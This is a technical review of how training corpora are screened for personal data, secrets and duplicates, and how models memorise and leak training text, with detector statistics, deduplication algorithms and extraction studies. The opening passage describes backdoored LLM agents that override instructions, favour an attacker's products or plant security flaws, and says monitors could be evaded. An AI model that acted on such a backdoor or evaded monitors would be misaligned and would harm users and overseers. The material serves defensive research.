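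The surrounding software has to enforce these limits, because the backdoor may override an instruction to the model not to share private data. Developers can also require a person to approve rare, risky actions such as deleting a database. Requiring approval for every action would make the agent nearly useless, and people who see hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

Developers can also monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which simple detectors of this kind almost perfectly separated normal from backdoored behaviour, without information about the trigger. Researchers had planted those backdoors for the experiments, and an attacker who knows how the detector works may be able to train a backdoor that evades it.

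Access restrictions work best against harm that requires a distinct action, such as contacting a strange server, and do little against harm in the agent's normal output. A shop agent must be able to recommend products, so no access rule will stop it from favouring the attacker's. Similarly, a coding agent with a backdoor can write a subtle security flaw into a program it has permission to edit.

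## Finding personal data, passwords and keys in a corpus

Unlike poisoned data, personal data and secrets rarely come from people trying to get past a filter. The detectors that need the least compute check only an item's format, while those that need more also use the surrounding text.

### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression is a pattern that describes the shape of a string. One for email addresses might match some letters, an @ sign, a domain name, a full stop and a short ending. Small details affect what a pattern matches. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual corpus of web pages and images, gives an email pattern that allows no hyphen before the @, so it does not match anne-marie@example.com. Its passport pattern accepts any run of 6 to 15 capital letters and digits, so it matches the word CHAPTER.

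In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote improved patterns and ran them over the Pile, an open corpus of 383 billion tokens. They checked 250 detections of each kind by hand to estimate how many were real.

| Item | Detections | Estimated real items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
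| US phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| US phone numbers starting +1 | 0.17 million | 0.03 million | 17% |

Phone number detection performed poorly even though extra rules required a valid area code and rejected numbers near words such as "ISBN". One false alarm was 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, which begins with 214, a Dallas area code. Subramani and colleagues did not measure recall. Measuring it would require people to read whole documents looking for missed items, which is slow and exposes the private data to more people.

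Card numbers allow a better test, because their last digit is a check digit. The Luhn algorithm checks it in three steps, shown here for 5555 5555 5555 4444, a number that payment companies publish for testing.

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. This turns two of the 4s into 8s and six of the 5s into 10s.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9, so each 10 becomes 1.
3. Add up all the digits. The doubled ones give 8 + 8 + 6 = 22 and the others give 4 + 4 + 30 = 38, for a total of 60. The number passes because 60 is a multiple of 10.

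The Luhn checksum can filter out strings of digits that aren't valid card numbers. Changing any single digit of a valid number makes it fail. A random string of digits passes one time in ten, so the test removes about 90% of random false alarms. A number can pass without belonging to a real card. The card pattern in *mOSCAR* checks only the length and the opening digits, and it misses numbers written with spaces.

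### Taggers for names and addresses

Names have no fixed format, and they are the personal data that detectors find most often. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which names made up 97.3% of the personal data that Presidio detected in C4. Presidio is a free Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a tagger, a small model trained to label each word in a text.

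A more recent tagger is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, described by de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. It reads up to 128 tokens on either side of each token and estimates whether that token begins, continues or ends an item in one of eight categories, such as a private person's name or a home address. A second step then chooses the most likely valid sequence of labels, in which, for example, no item ends before it begins. Users can adjust this step to favour recall or precision.

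On a large set of synthetic examples, de Bourcy and colleagues measured 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision, counting individual tokens. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same model on 2,000 examples from the same dataset but counted an item as correct only if its start and end were exactly right. This gave 84.9% recall and 86.2% precision. The stricter measure matters for masking because a half-masked phone number may still be easy to complete.

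De Bourcy and colleagues also tested how much the tagger depends on clues such as "my home phone number is".

| Type of data | Recall without a clue | Recall after a clue | Precision after a clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Person's name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Account number | 79.7% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Secret | 36.1% | 70.8% | 98.7% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 99.3% |
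| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 98.9% |

These were short artificial sentences, and names are harder to detect in realistic text. Uppala reported that on English customer-support messages, the tagger had an F1 score of 0.98 for email addresses but 0.39 for names. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

The tagger can find some disguised items. It caught 97.6% of email addresses written in forms such as "name[at]example[dot]com", but with only 56.1% precision. It also caught 67.4% of items whose digits were spelled out as words.

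Performance also depends on language. When a clue came before the item, de Bourcy and colleagues measured 95.6% recall in English, 79.0% in Hindi, 78.6% in Mandarin, 71.9% in Arabic and 71.5% in Turkish. Korean had 82.1% recall but the lowest precision, at 65.1%. Uppala found much worse results for people's names in general text, with an average F1 of 0.21 for seven languages in the Latin alphabet, 0.04 for Farsi and 0.03 for Ukrainian. Those scores probably understate the tagger's value for privacy, because it is meant to ignore public figures, who appear often in such text. But that doesn't explain the gap between languages, and the alphabet alone doesn't either, since Hindi, which uses a different script, scored 0.27. Uppala suspects a lack of training data in some languages.

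Soldaini and colleagues rejected taggers for Dolma in 2024 because they were too slow, but cost is now a weaker objection. Privacy Filter uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters for each token. One H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed could process ten trillion tokens in about 700 hours, for $1,400. Small models often use the chip far less efficiently, but even at a fiftieth of that speed the cost would be about $70,000.

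Even a very good detector misses many items in a large corpus. If a corpus has ten million email addresses and recall is 98%, 200,000 addresses remain. At 96.2%, Privacy Filter's recall for addresses that appear without a clue, 380,000 remain. De Bourcy and colleagues also warn that the tagger is more likely to miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so people with such names get less protection.

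### Random-looking strings and live keys

Many services issue keys in a recognisable format, which a pattern can find. For other secrets, scanners measure how random a string looks, using its entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c. In "password", the letter s makes up 2/8 of the characters and each of the other six letters makes up 1/8, so H = (2/8 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.75 bits.

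| String | Characters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| password | 8, with one repeated | 2.75 bits |
| q7Zt9LmX2vKc4RbW8nYd | 20, all different | 4.32 bits |

A scanner that flags every string above 3.5 bits of entropy per character would catch a random key but miss the word "password", which some people do use as their password. It would also miss short secrets, because a string of eight characters can't exceed 3 bits however random it is. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) therefore treats short secrets below 3.5 bits as a separate category, along with values stored under variable names that suggest a secret.

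Entropy checks also flag harmless strings that look random. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of keys exposed in web applications, lists encoded images, deliberately scrambled code and file names that contain hashes as examples. Its main remedy is to flag a string only if a label such as "apiKey" appears next to it.

Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine scanners over 818 code repositories with 15,084 known secrets. Gitleaks, a free scanner, had the best recall, at 88%, but only 46% precision. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, at 75%, but was not among the top three for recall. The recall figures may be too high because the creators of the test set used patterns to find candidate secrets, so secrets that fit no known pattern would be missing from it.

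The scanners have changed since then, but small differences in the surrounding text still matter. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), Gitleaks missed a test key when it was followed by any of eight of 16 characters that commonly follow keys in real code. TruffleHog, another free scanner, found all the Amazon cloud access keys when the matching secret key was in the same file, but none when they stood alone. Cleaning rules that delete single lines or paragraphs could delete one key of a pair and leave the other, which is a reason to scan for secrets first.

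A trained tagger can use more of the context. On real code, Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the tokens in secrets, with 74.7% precision. That recall is far higher than its recall for secrets in the artificial sentences, probably because secrets in code usually have labels.

The surest way to recognise a working key is to try it. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes how TruffleHog contacts the relevant service and counts a secret as live only if the service accepts it. This gives very few false alarms, but it misses passwords for systems that the scanner can't reach and keys that stopped working before the test. Live checks are therefore better for measuring a problem and warning owners than for screening a corpus, where a developer loses almost nothing by deleting expired keys too.

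### Language models as detectors

General language models can use meaning to help rule out strings that only look like secrets. *Argus* (2025) uses one to filter out false alarms such as a public web address with the login "readonly:readonly". Developers can also change what a general model looks for by rewriting its instructions, whereas Privacy Filter needs further training. This is useful because there is no standard list of types of personal data. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) cites research showing that corpus makers classify personal data in very different ways, which also makes their detection rates hard to compare.

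On synthetic medical questions, Uppala found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had higher recall than Privacy Filter (94.9% against 81.8%) and a higher F1 score (0.70 against 0.46). But on the dataset where Privacy Filter scored 0.86, GPT-4o scored 0.54, partly because it often marked the boundaries of items incorrectly. Some training on similar text can make up for a tagger's small size. After de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of the examples in a set of medical and legal questions, its recall rose from 79.5% to 96.0% and its precision from 41.4% to 96.3%.

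The hardest task is to find sensitive facts about identifiable people, such as an illness or a criminal record. Japanese law gives these facts special protection. Minamoto and colleagues trained several classifiers for this task and ran them on 1.06 million Japanese web pages that contained names. Two people then checked samples of the pages each classifier had flagged.

| Detector | Pages that really contained sensitive personal facts |
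|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 22–23% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 45–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a large language model | 69–71% |

ModernBERT scored above 95% on every measure in earlier tests, but a tenth of the examples in those tests were sensitive, a far larger share than on the web. Most of the texts it wrongly flagged were about a sensitive subject, such as medical care, but revealed nothing about a named person.

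The word-count classifier could process all 184 million pages in the corpus in a day on eight ordinary processor cores, while ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight graphics chips. Minamoto and colleagues therefore suggest using the fast classifier to find pages on sensitive subjects and a better model to examine only those pages.

### When no single fact identifies the person

A text can identify someone without containing a name, a number or an address. A town of 30,000 people might have 15 dentists, only one of whom has triplets. A forum post about the depression of "our dentist, the one with the triplets" would identify that dentist to people in the town. A pattern search would miss the post, and a tagger may miss it too, because "dentist" and "triplets" are ordinary words.

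Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested a similar case with invented medical records. They gave each of 100 fictional patients a made-up medicine that no other patient took, then masked the records with Privacy Filter. The filter replaced identifiers such as names and addresses but left medicines that could identify a patient, because medicine is not one of its categories.

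The relevant facts may also be far apart. A page might name a patient in its first paragraph and describe "her" diagnosis much later. Minamoto and colleagues point out that a detector has to find both parts and connect them. De Bourcy and colleagues tested a simple case, in which a writer says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number later. The further apart the two statements were, the more often Privacy Filter missed the number.

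The same kind of item can also be harmless in another context. The address of a president's official residence is public knowledge, but a private person's address in the same format is not.

### Dropping, masking and substituting

Dropping a document, masking a sensitive item in it and replacing it with an invented one each leave the model with different text to learn from. For example, if a village website lists a phone number for booking the hall, dropping the page also removes the rest of its text, while masking or replacing the number would keep that text.

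| Choice | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Keep | Call Maria Okafor on 020 7946 0812 to book the hall. |
| Drop | Nothing from this page |
| Mask | Call NAME on PHONE to book the hall. |
| Substitute | Call Helen Marsh on 020 7946 0355 to book the hall. |

Dropping the whole page is safest for the people whose data it contains, because it also removes details that the detector missed. But it discards the rest of the page too, and it disproportionately removes text that normally includes contact details, such as notices from clubs and small businesses.

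Masking removes much less text than dropping whole documents, so false alarms do less damage. At the precision that Subramani and colleagues measured, masking every suspected US phone number in the Pile would replace about a million harmless numbers, whereas dropping would remove every document that contained one. Still, replacing 2147483647 with a placeholder could make a program meaningless. Masked text also teaches the model to write placeholders where people would write names and numbers.

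Replacing personal data with invented values keeps the text natural. It also offers some protection for items that the detector misses, because nobody can easily tell a real phone number from the invented ones around it. If the detected numbers were masked instead, any number that remained would probably be real. The replacements have to be consistent, or one person may have several names in the same story. An invented number may also belong to a real person.

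Replacing revealing facts can introduce errors. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a rewriting model replaced a patient's name, address, date of birth and unique made-up medicine. The new medicine was imatinib, a leukaemia drug, although the record listed only high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such records could learn false connections between drugs and diseases.

### What open corpora remove

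Most openly documented corpora search for only a few easily recognised items.

| Corpus | Items | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma, web pages | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | Up to five are masked; a page with six or more is dropped |
| Dolma, Reddit posts | The same | The post is dropped |
| Dolma, code | The same, plus secrets | As for web pages, but any file with a suspected secret is dropped |
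| FineWeb and *GlotCC* | Email addresses, public IP addresses | Stand-in addresses replace them |
| *mOSCAR* | Email, phone, card, IP and passport numbers | Removed |

Soldaini and colleagues treat Reddit posts more strictly because many are short, so removing one loses little. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, uses the same software as FineWeb. It replaces every email address with one of two standard example addresses but skips phone numbers because the patterns produce too many false positives. That choice is understandable given the 22% precision in the Pile, but it leaves every real phone number in place.

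None of these corpora removes names in general. Models should learn about public figures such as Marie Curie, and a tagger that can't reliably separate public from private people would remove much of the historical information in a corpus. Minamoto and colleagues report that *Common Corpus* goes further than the corpora in the table by using Presidio together with its own patterns. They also report that Dolma 3 uses a language model to find personal data, but only in certain parts such as PDF documents.

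*Apertus* (2025) documents an open Swiss model trained on 1,811 languages. Its developers removed personal data from the corpus. They also removed pages from websites that had blocked popular AI crawlers by January 2025, even if the pages came from older crawls. The second step works equally well in every language and needs no detector. However, it protects people only if the site's owner has blocked the crawlers, and people whose details appear on someone else's site can't control that.

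### What audits have found

The Pile contains an estimated 12.6 million email addresses, or about one for every 30,000 tokens. In the Japanese corpus, Minamoto and colleagues found sensitive facts about identifiable people in 1,216 of 2.61 million pages. At that rate, the full corpus would contain about 86,000 such pages. The true number is probably higher, because they examined only pages on which software had detected a name and that two small language models had both flagged.

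The text people type into chatbots also contains secrets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of conversations about programming, manually inspected 209 flagged conversations and found real keys in 111.

In the largest of these audits of personal data, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images collected through Common Crawl. Presidio flagged so many harmless strings that they checked its results by hand. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, including some that belonged to children.

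The auditors also searched for CVs by keyword. They could download 3,634 of the matching images, and 805 of these showed legible CVs that were not obviously fake. They matched 168 of the CVs to real people through online profiles or news articles, requiring at least three details to agree. Scaling up gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such CVs in the full dataset. Some CVs gave the writer's disability, race or religion, or their children's birth dates. This information was in the images, so a search of the captions alone would have missed much of it.

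The creators of CommonPool tried to protect people by blurring faces. They reported a recall of 90.5% for their face detector, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million faces.

Leon's team at Truffle Security scanned the 2.67 billion pages in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive and found 11,908 different passwords and keys that still worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one in a thousand. Many of the keys were in the code behind the pages, which text extraction usually removes, so a finished text corpus would contain fewer. The team also helped service providers cancel or replace several thousand keys. Cancelling a key makes it harmless even if a model later repeats it, but personal data such as a home address can't be cancelled.

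Almost two thirds of the secrets appeared on more than one page. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. A scanner that doesn't recognise that key's format would leave every copy in the corpus.

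## Removing repeated text to reduce memorisation

Language models are most likely to memorise text that is repeated in the corpus, so the WalkScore key that appeared 57,029 times in Common Crawl was a greater risk than a key on a single page. Deduplication reduces this risk even when no detector flags the text as sensitive. But it keeps one copy of each repeated passage, so developers still have to search for secrets and personal data.

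### Measuring memorisation

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, define memorisation by what a model outputs. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if

- the training data contain a passage p of k tokens directly followed by s, and
- the model, given p, outputs exactly s when it always picks the most likely next token.

Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "For bookings ring Ana on 020 7946 0127". If the model completes "For bookings ring Ana on" with that number, the number is extractable with five words of context.

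Developers can run this test because they have the corpus, and it shows them something close to the worst case. Most attackers don't have the preceding text, so they have to invent prompts, or let the model write freely and pick out whatever looks memorised. Tests that imitate these attackers find less memorised text, but give a better idea of the practical danger.

A developer can also calculate how probable the model considers a string, without generating any text:

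P(s given p) = p(s₁ | p) × p(s₂ | p, s₁) × …

Here s₁ and s₂ are the first and second tokens of the string. The string's probability can reveal a risk that the extraction test misses. If the model gives Ana's number a probability of 0.1%, the number is probably not its most likely answer. But someone who asks 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63% chance of seeing it at least once, although they may not know which of the answers is right.

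A high probability doesn't prove memorisation, because any competent model can continue "Monday, Tuesday". Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, point out that most measures therefore compare the model with some reference. Theirs is a second model trained in the same way on the other half of the data:

advantage = (1/T) Σ [log p_model(token) − log p_reference(token)]

The sum runs over the T tokens of the sensitive string. Both models learn what days of the week look like, so that knowledge cancels out, but only one was trained on Ana's number. A related measure, exposure, ranks the true value among decoys of the same type. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) makes the most direct comparison, between models that trained on a given text and models that did not. It used 400 models, and training that many large models would be far too expensive.

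### The first extraction attacks

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested the once-common assumption that models trained on huge deduplicated corpora would not reproduce individual passages. They had GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, generate 600,000 passages, some from an empty prompt and some from a few words of web text, and then ranked the passages by signs of memorisation. One sign was that GPT-2 assigned a passage a high probability but a file-compression program could not shrink it much.

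The team checked 1,800 highly ranked passages and found that 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data. Sixteen contained contact details of private individuals, and some of the copied text had since disappeared from the web. The true total was probably much higher, because the team checked so few passages. Small changes to a prompt also made a large difference to how much text GPT-2 reproduced. It continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but "pi is 3.14159" with the first 799.

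One page in GPT-2's training corpus listed Reddit links, some of them many times, which let researchers study the effect of repetition. The largest GPT-2 model reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, reproduced none unless it was given part of the link.

The 2022 study measured these effects systematically. Carlini and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, passages from their own training corpus, the Pile. They checked whether each model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Three things increased extraction:

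- **Model size.** A model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Repetition.** The share rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

These shares are high because the sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages. In a random sample, the largest model correctly completed 7% of passages 1,000 tokens long. GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, completed 2%, so some passages could be completed because they were predictable.

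Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied the text that models generate without a prompt. The models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If output had been proportional to the number of copies, the ratio would have been ten. Removing nine of ten copies therefore cuts the risk that a model will reproduce the passage by far more than 90%.

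### Finding exact repeats

The simplest form of deduplication hashes each document and keeps only one document per hash. This misses a paragraph copied into two otherwise different pages. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find such passages.

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. List every position in the sequence, and sort the positions alphabetically by the text that starts there. This list is a suffix array.
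3. Compare each entry with the next. Repeated passages are now neighbours, because they begin with the same text.
4. If two neighbours share at least 50 tokens, delete the extra copy.

In the word "banana", for example, the text from the second letter is "anana" and the text from the fourth is "ana". These are neighbours in the sorted list, which shows that "ana" occurs twice.

Sorting avoids comparing every passage with every other. Building the list for C4, which is 350 gigabytes of text, took less than 12 hours on one large machine. The method removed 7.18% of C4's tokens, although C4's creators had already deduplicated it. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times.

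Lee and colleagues checked repeated passages of 25 tokens by hand and found no false positives, then doubled the minimum length to 50 tokens to be cautious. A longer minimum protects common phrases from deletion, but the method then can't find a repeated phone number unless some of the surrounding text repeats too.

### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Some documents are almost identical, such as copies of a news story that differ only in their opening line, or advertisements that differ only in the name of a city. Lee and colleagues used MinHash, a technique from 1997, to find such near-duplicates without comparing every document with every other.

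1. Split each document into overlapping five-word phrases. The similarity s of two documents is the number of phrases they share divided by the number of different phrases in both together.
2. Apply a hash function to every phrase in a document and keep the smallest result. Each phrase in the two documents is equally likely to give the smallest result, so the two documents have the same minimum with probability s.
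3. Repeat this with many different hash functions, and divide the results into b groups of r.
4. Treat two documents as a possible match if all r results agree in at least one group.
5. Compare the possible matches more carefully, and keep one document from each set of near-duplicates.

The chance that all r results in one group agree is s^r, so the chance that a group fails to match is 1 − s^r. All b groups fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of a match is therefore

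1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Lee and colleagues used 450 groups of 20 hash functions, or 9,000 in total. For two documents with a similarity of 0.8, the chance that any given group matches, s^r, is 0.8^20, or about 0.0115. The chance that at least one group matches is then 1 − 0.9885^450, or about 99.5%. At a similarity of 0.5, s^r is about one in a million and the chance of at least one match is 0.04%. The method therefore catches nearly all close copies and spends little time on unrelated pages. At a similarity of 0.7, it matches about 30% of pairs, and the closer comparison then rejects these because they fall below the team's threshold of 0.8.

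Filtering out near-duplicates removed 3.04% of C4's documents and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles that often appear on several sites. The largest set of near-duplicates in C4 contained 250,933 documents.

### How much deduplication reduces copying

Lee and colleagues measured the effect by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on deduplicated versions. The other two teams later tested the same models in different ways. The table compares the original with the version that had no exact repeats of 50 tokens.

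| Test | Original C4 | Deduplicated C4 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: share of unprompted output copied from the training data | 1.57% | 0.17% | 9-fold |
| Kandpal and colleagues: different training passages in a million unprompted samples | 1,427,212 | 68,090 | 21-fold |
| Carlini and colleagues: passages completed after the true preceding text | 3.6% | 1.2% | 3-fold |

The last row covers passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original corpus. Deduplication helped least in this test, which comes closest to the worst case. It also gave no measurable protection for passages that originally appeared more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication missed some copies of these passages.

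Other models benefited even less. The Pythia models were trained on either the Pile or a deduplicated copy of it. According to *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised 1.62% of its training sequences, and the deduplicated models only slightly less. A possible reason is that the deduplicated models were trained on one and a half passes over their smaller corpus. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) also found only a slight reduction in the total amount of extractable text, but attributes it to deduplication that was too coarse, which may also have contributed.

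### What newer studies have changed

Recent experiments confirm that repetition matters, but the size of the effect depends on how it is measured. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) planted test strings in a 210-billion-token corpus and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it. Raising the number of copies of a string of rare tokens from one to 16 doubled its measured privacy risk. This result isn't comparable with the thousandfold increase in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, because Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how easily a test can tell that a string was in the training data, while Kandpal and colleagues measured how often the model writes it.

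Repetition has a similar effect in fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues planted their invented medical records 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, and leakage generally rose with the number of copies. Each level had only 20 different records, and some groups were harder to memorise than others, so the study gives little evidence of exactly how leakage increases with repetition.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on sensitive records. When they stopped training each model at the point where it did best on unseen data, larger models did not consistently memorise more. This doesn't contradict the older results linking model size to memorisation, which came from pretraining on much more text. It does suggest that the length of training can matter more than model size when the dataset is small.

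The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports research from Stanford and Yale which found that versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had stored large portions of text. This shows that memorisation persists in frontier models, but not how well the companies deduplicate, because outsiders can't tell how often the text appeared in the companies' corpora. Researchers can compare memorisation with repetition in the Pythia models, but the largest of these has only 12 billion parameters.

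### Near copies add up

Near-duplicate detection needs a similarity threshold, and a few changes can take a copied document below it. A 1,000-word page contains 996 five-word phrases. Each changed word alters five of them, so 23 scattered changes reduce the copy's similarity to the original from 1 to 0.79, just below Lee and colleagues' threshold.

Such copies still help a model memorise the text they share. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books with artificial 100-token passages inserted. They tested how well a score based on the model's probabilities could separate the inserted passages from similar ones the model had never read. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

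| Copies inserted | Result |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten identical | 0.90 |
| Ten, with 4 tokens changed in all but the original | 0.87 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens changed in all but the original | 0.68 |

Ten slightly different copies therefore caused almost as much memorisation as ten identical ones. A larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), estimated how much altered copies contribute to memorisation. Across four models from different developers, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 0.60–0.65 times as much as an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced contributed 0.13–0.19 times as much.

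Shared wording contributed much more to memorisation than shared meaning did. Paraphrases by three language models counted for only 0.13–0.34 of an exact copy, and those that reused more of the original wording counted for more. Automatic rewriting may therefore reduce memorisation of repeated text if it changes most of the wording. All these experiments used extra training on already trained models of up to about 3 billion parameters, so the relative importance of wording and meaning could differ in large models trained from scratch.

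The same team looked for near copies in SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-duplicate documents. They took 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the corpus for altered versions. Scaling up to the full corpus, they estimated that each passage had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing every passage that shared an unbroken run of 50 tokens with the original would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits. If each of those adds 0.3 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and their effects add up, they are equivalent to 750 exact copies.

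These passages were unusually repetitive, and the researchers don't expect a randomly chosen passage to have many near copies. But personal information can repeat in this way, as when a job-seeker posts slightly different versions of a CV on a dozen sites, each with the same home address.

A model can even output a passage that never appeared verbatim in its training data. In a replication of other researchers' work, Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences word for word, although its training data did not contain them in that exact form. Failing to find an exact string in a corpus therefore doesn't prove that a model can't reproduce it.

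### Secrets inside different documents

Templates can repeat a secret in documents that are otherwise different. An estate agent might publish 3,000 property listings, each with its own description and the same private mobile number at the bottom. MinHash would treat the listings as different documents. If the repeated line is shorter than 50 tokens, the exact method would miss it too, and all 3,000 copies of the number would stay in the training data.

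In the opposite pattern, the template stays the same and the details change. Shilov and colleagues found many Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. A strict filter might delete most of them as near copies, although each contains something new.

Text can also repeat within a single document. GPT-2's corpus had no duplicate documents, yet Carlini and colleagues extracted an 87-character random string that appeared ten times, all on one page. Deduplication that only compares whole documents can't catch such repeats.

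Developers could partly close this gap by counting repeats of the personal data and secrets that their detectors find, rather than repeats of the surrounding passages. A mobile number that appears 3,000 times would then stand out, whatever text surrounds it. This would work only for items the detectors recognise, and it would also flag the public numbers of banks and emergency services.

### Text that appears only once

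Removing every repeat would still leave one copy of each secret. Models rarely memorise text that appears only once in pretraining, but it does happen, as with the password in the *Hubble* experiments mentioned earlier. The risk may be greater for a password that appears near the end of training than for the same password near the start. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model forgets much of what it learned from a batch of text as training continues, and that traces of text from late in training were easier to detect.

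Text that appears only once in the corpus can also be repeated during training, because developers often train on the same data for several passes. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes made training text about three times as likely to appear in a model's output. Text in small fine-tuning datasets is particularly vulnerable to memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave each clinical case in a set an invented patient identifier, which appeared in only one training example. They later asked the model for the diagnosis using only the identifier.

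Memorisation in their experiments kept rising until models had trained for about ten times as long as was best for performance on unseen data. Stopping training at the best point prevented much of it, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details, which make up most sensitive information. Deduplication can't reduce any of this memorisation, so developers have to remove the secret itself or change how they train. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that deduplication is not enough to protect passwords and medical records, which they think should never be in training data.

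### The effect on model quality

Moderate deduplication seems to make models slightly better, or at least no worse. In Lee and colleagues' tests, models trained on deduplicated text predicted ordinary unseen text about as well as the model trained on the original data. On Wikipedia articles, removing exact repeats lowered the perplexity of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by almost 3 points, compared with differences of about 1 point between training runs of a smaller model. The deduplicated models did worse only on test passages that also had copies in the original training data, which gave the original model an unfair advantage.

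A smaller corpus also takes less time to train on. Removing near-duplicates from C4 cut the time for two passes of training from about 131 hours to 126. The saving can be much larger for other corpora. SlimPajama, for example, is 49.6% smaller than the data it was made from.

Stricter removal is riskier, and there is little evidence on it. Shilov and colleagues suggest that deleting every repeated run of 20 tokens would catch many of the most harmful near copies, but could also remove valuable text and leave gaps within documents. Lee and colleagues point out that credits and source notes often repeat, so a filter might delete an author's name but keep the text they wrote. Some repetition is also useful, because a model has to memorise facts to answer questions without looking them up. Neither team measured these drawbacks.

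## How much a model still leaks after screening

Researchers test whether screening reduces leakage by training models on screened and unscreened versions of the same text and attacking both. In these tests, screening nearly eliminates leakage of the details it removes but barely reduces leakage of those it misses. Most of the tests fine-tune an existing model on a small set of sensitive records, so they are weaker evidence about pretraining.

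### Masking personal details

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of masking in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, healthcare reviews, and emails from the energy company Enron that US regulators had made public. Before fine-tuning some of the models, they used taggers to find 21 types of personal detail, such as names, and replaced each detail found with a placeholder.

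They then tried three attacks:

- **Extraction.** The attacker lets the model write freely and collects the personal details it produces.
- **Reconstruction.** The attacker has a sentence with a name masked and uses the model to fill the gap.
- **Inference.** The attacker also has 100 candidate names, one of which is correct.

The table shows results for a 774-million-parameter model trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. These include results with differential privacy, a training method explained below.

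| | No protection | Masking | Differential privacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details extracted | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed | 18% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Names inferred from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Perplexity on unseen cases | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

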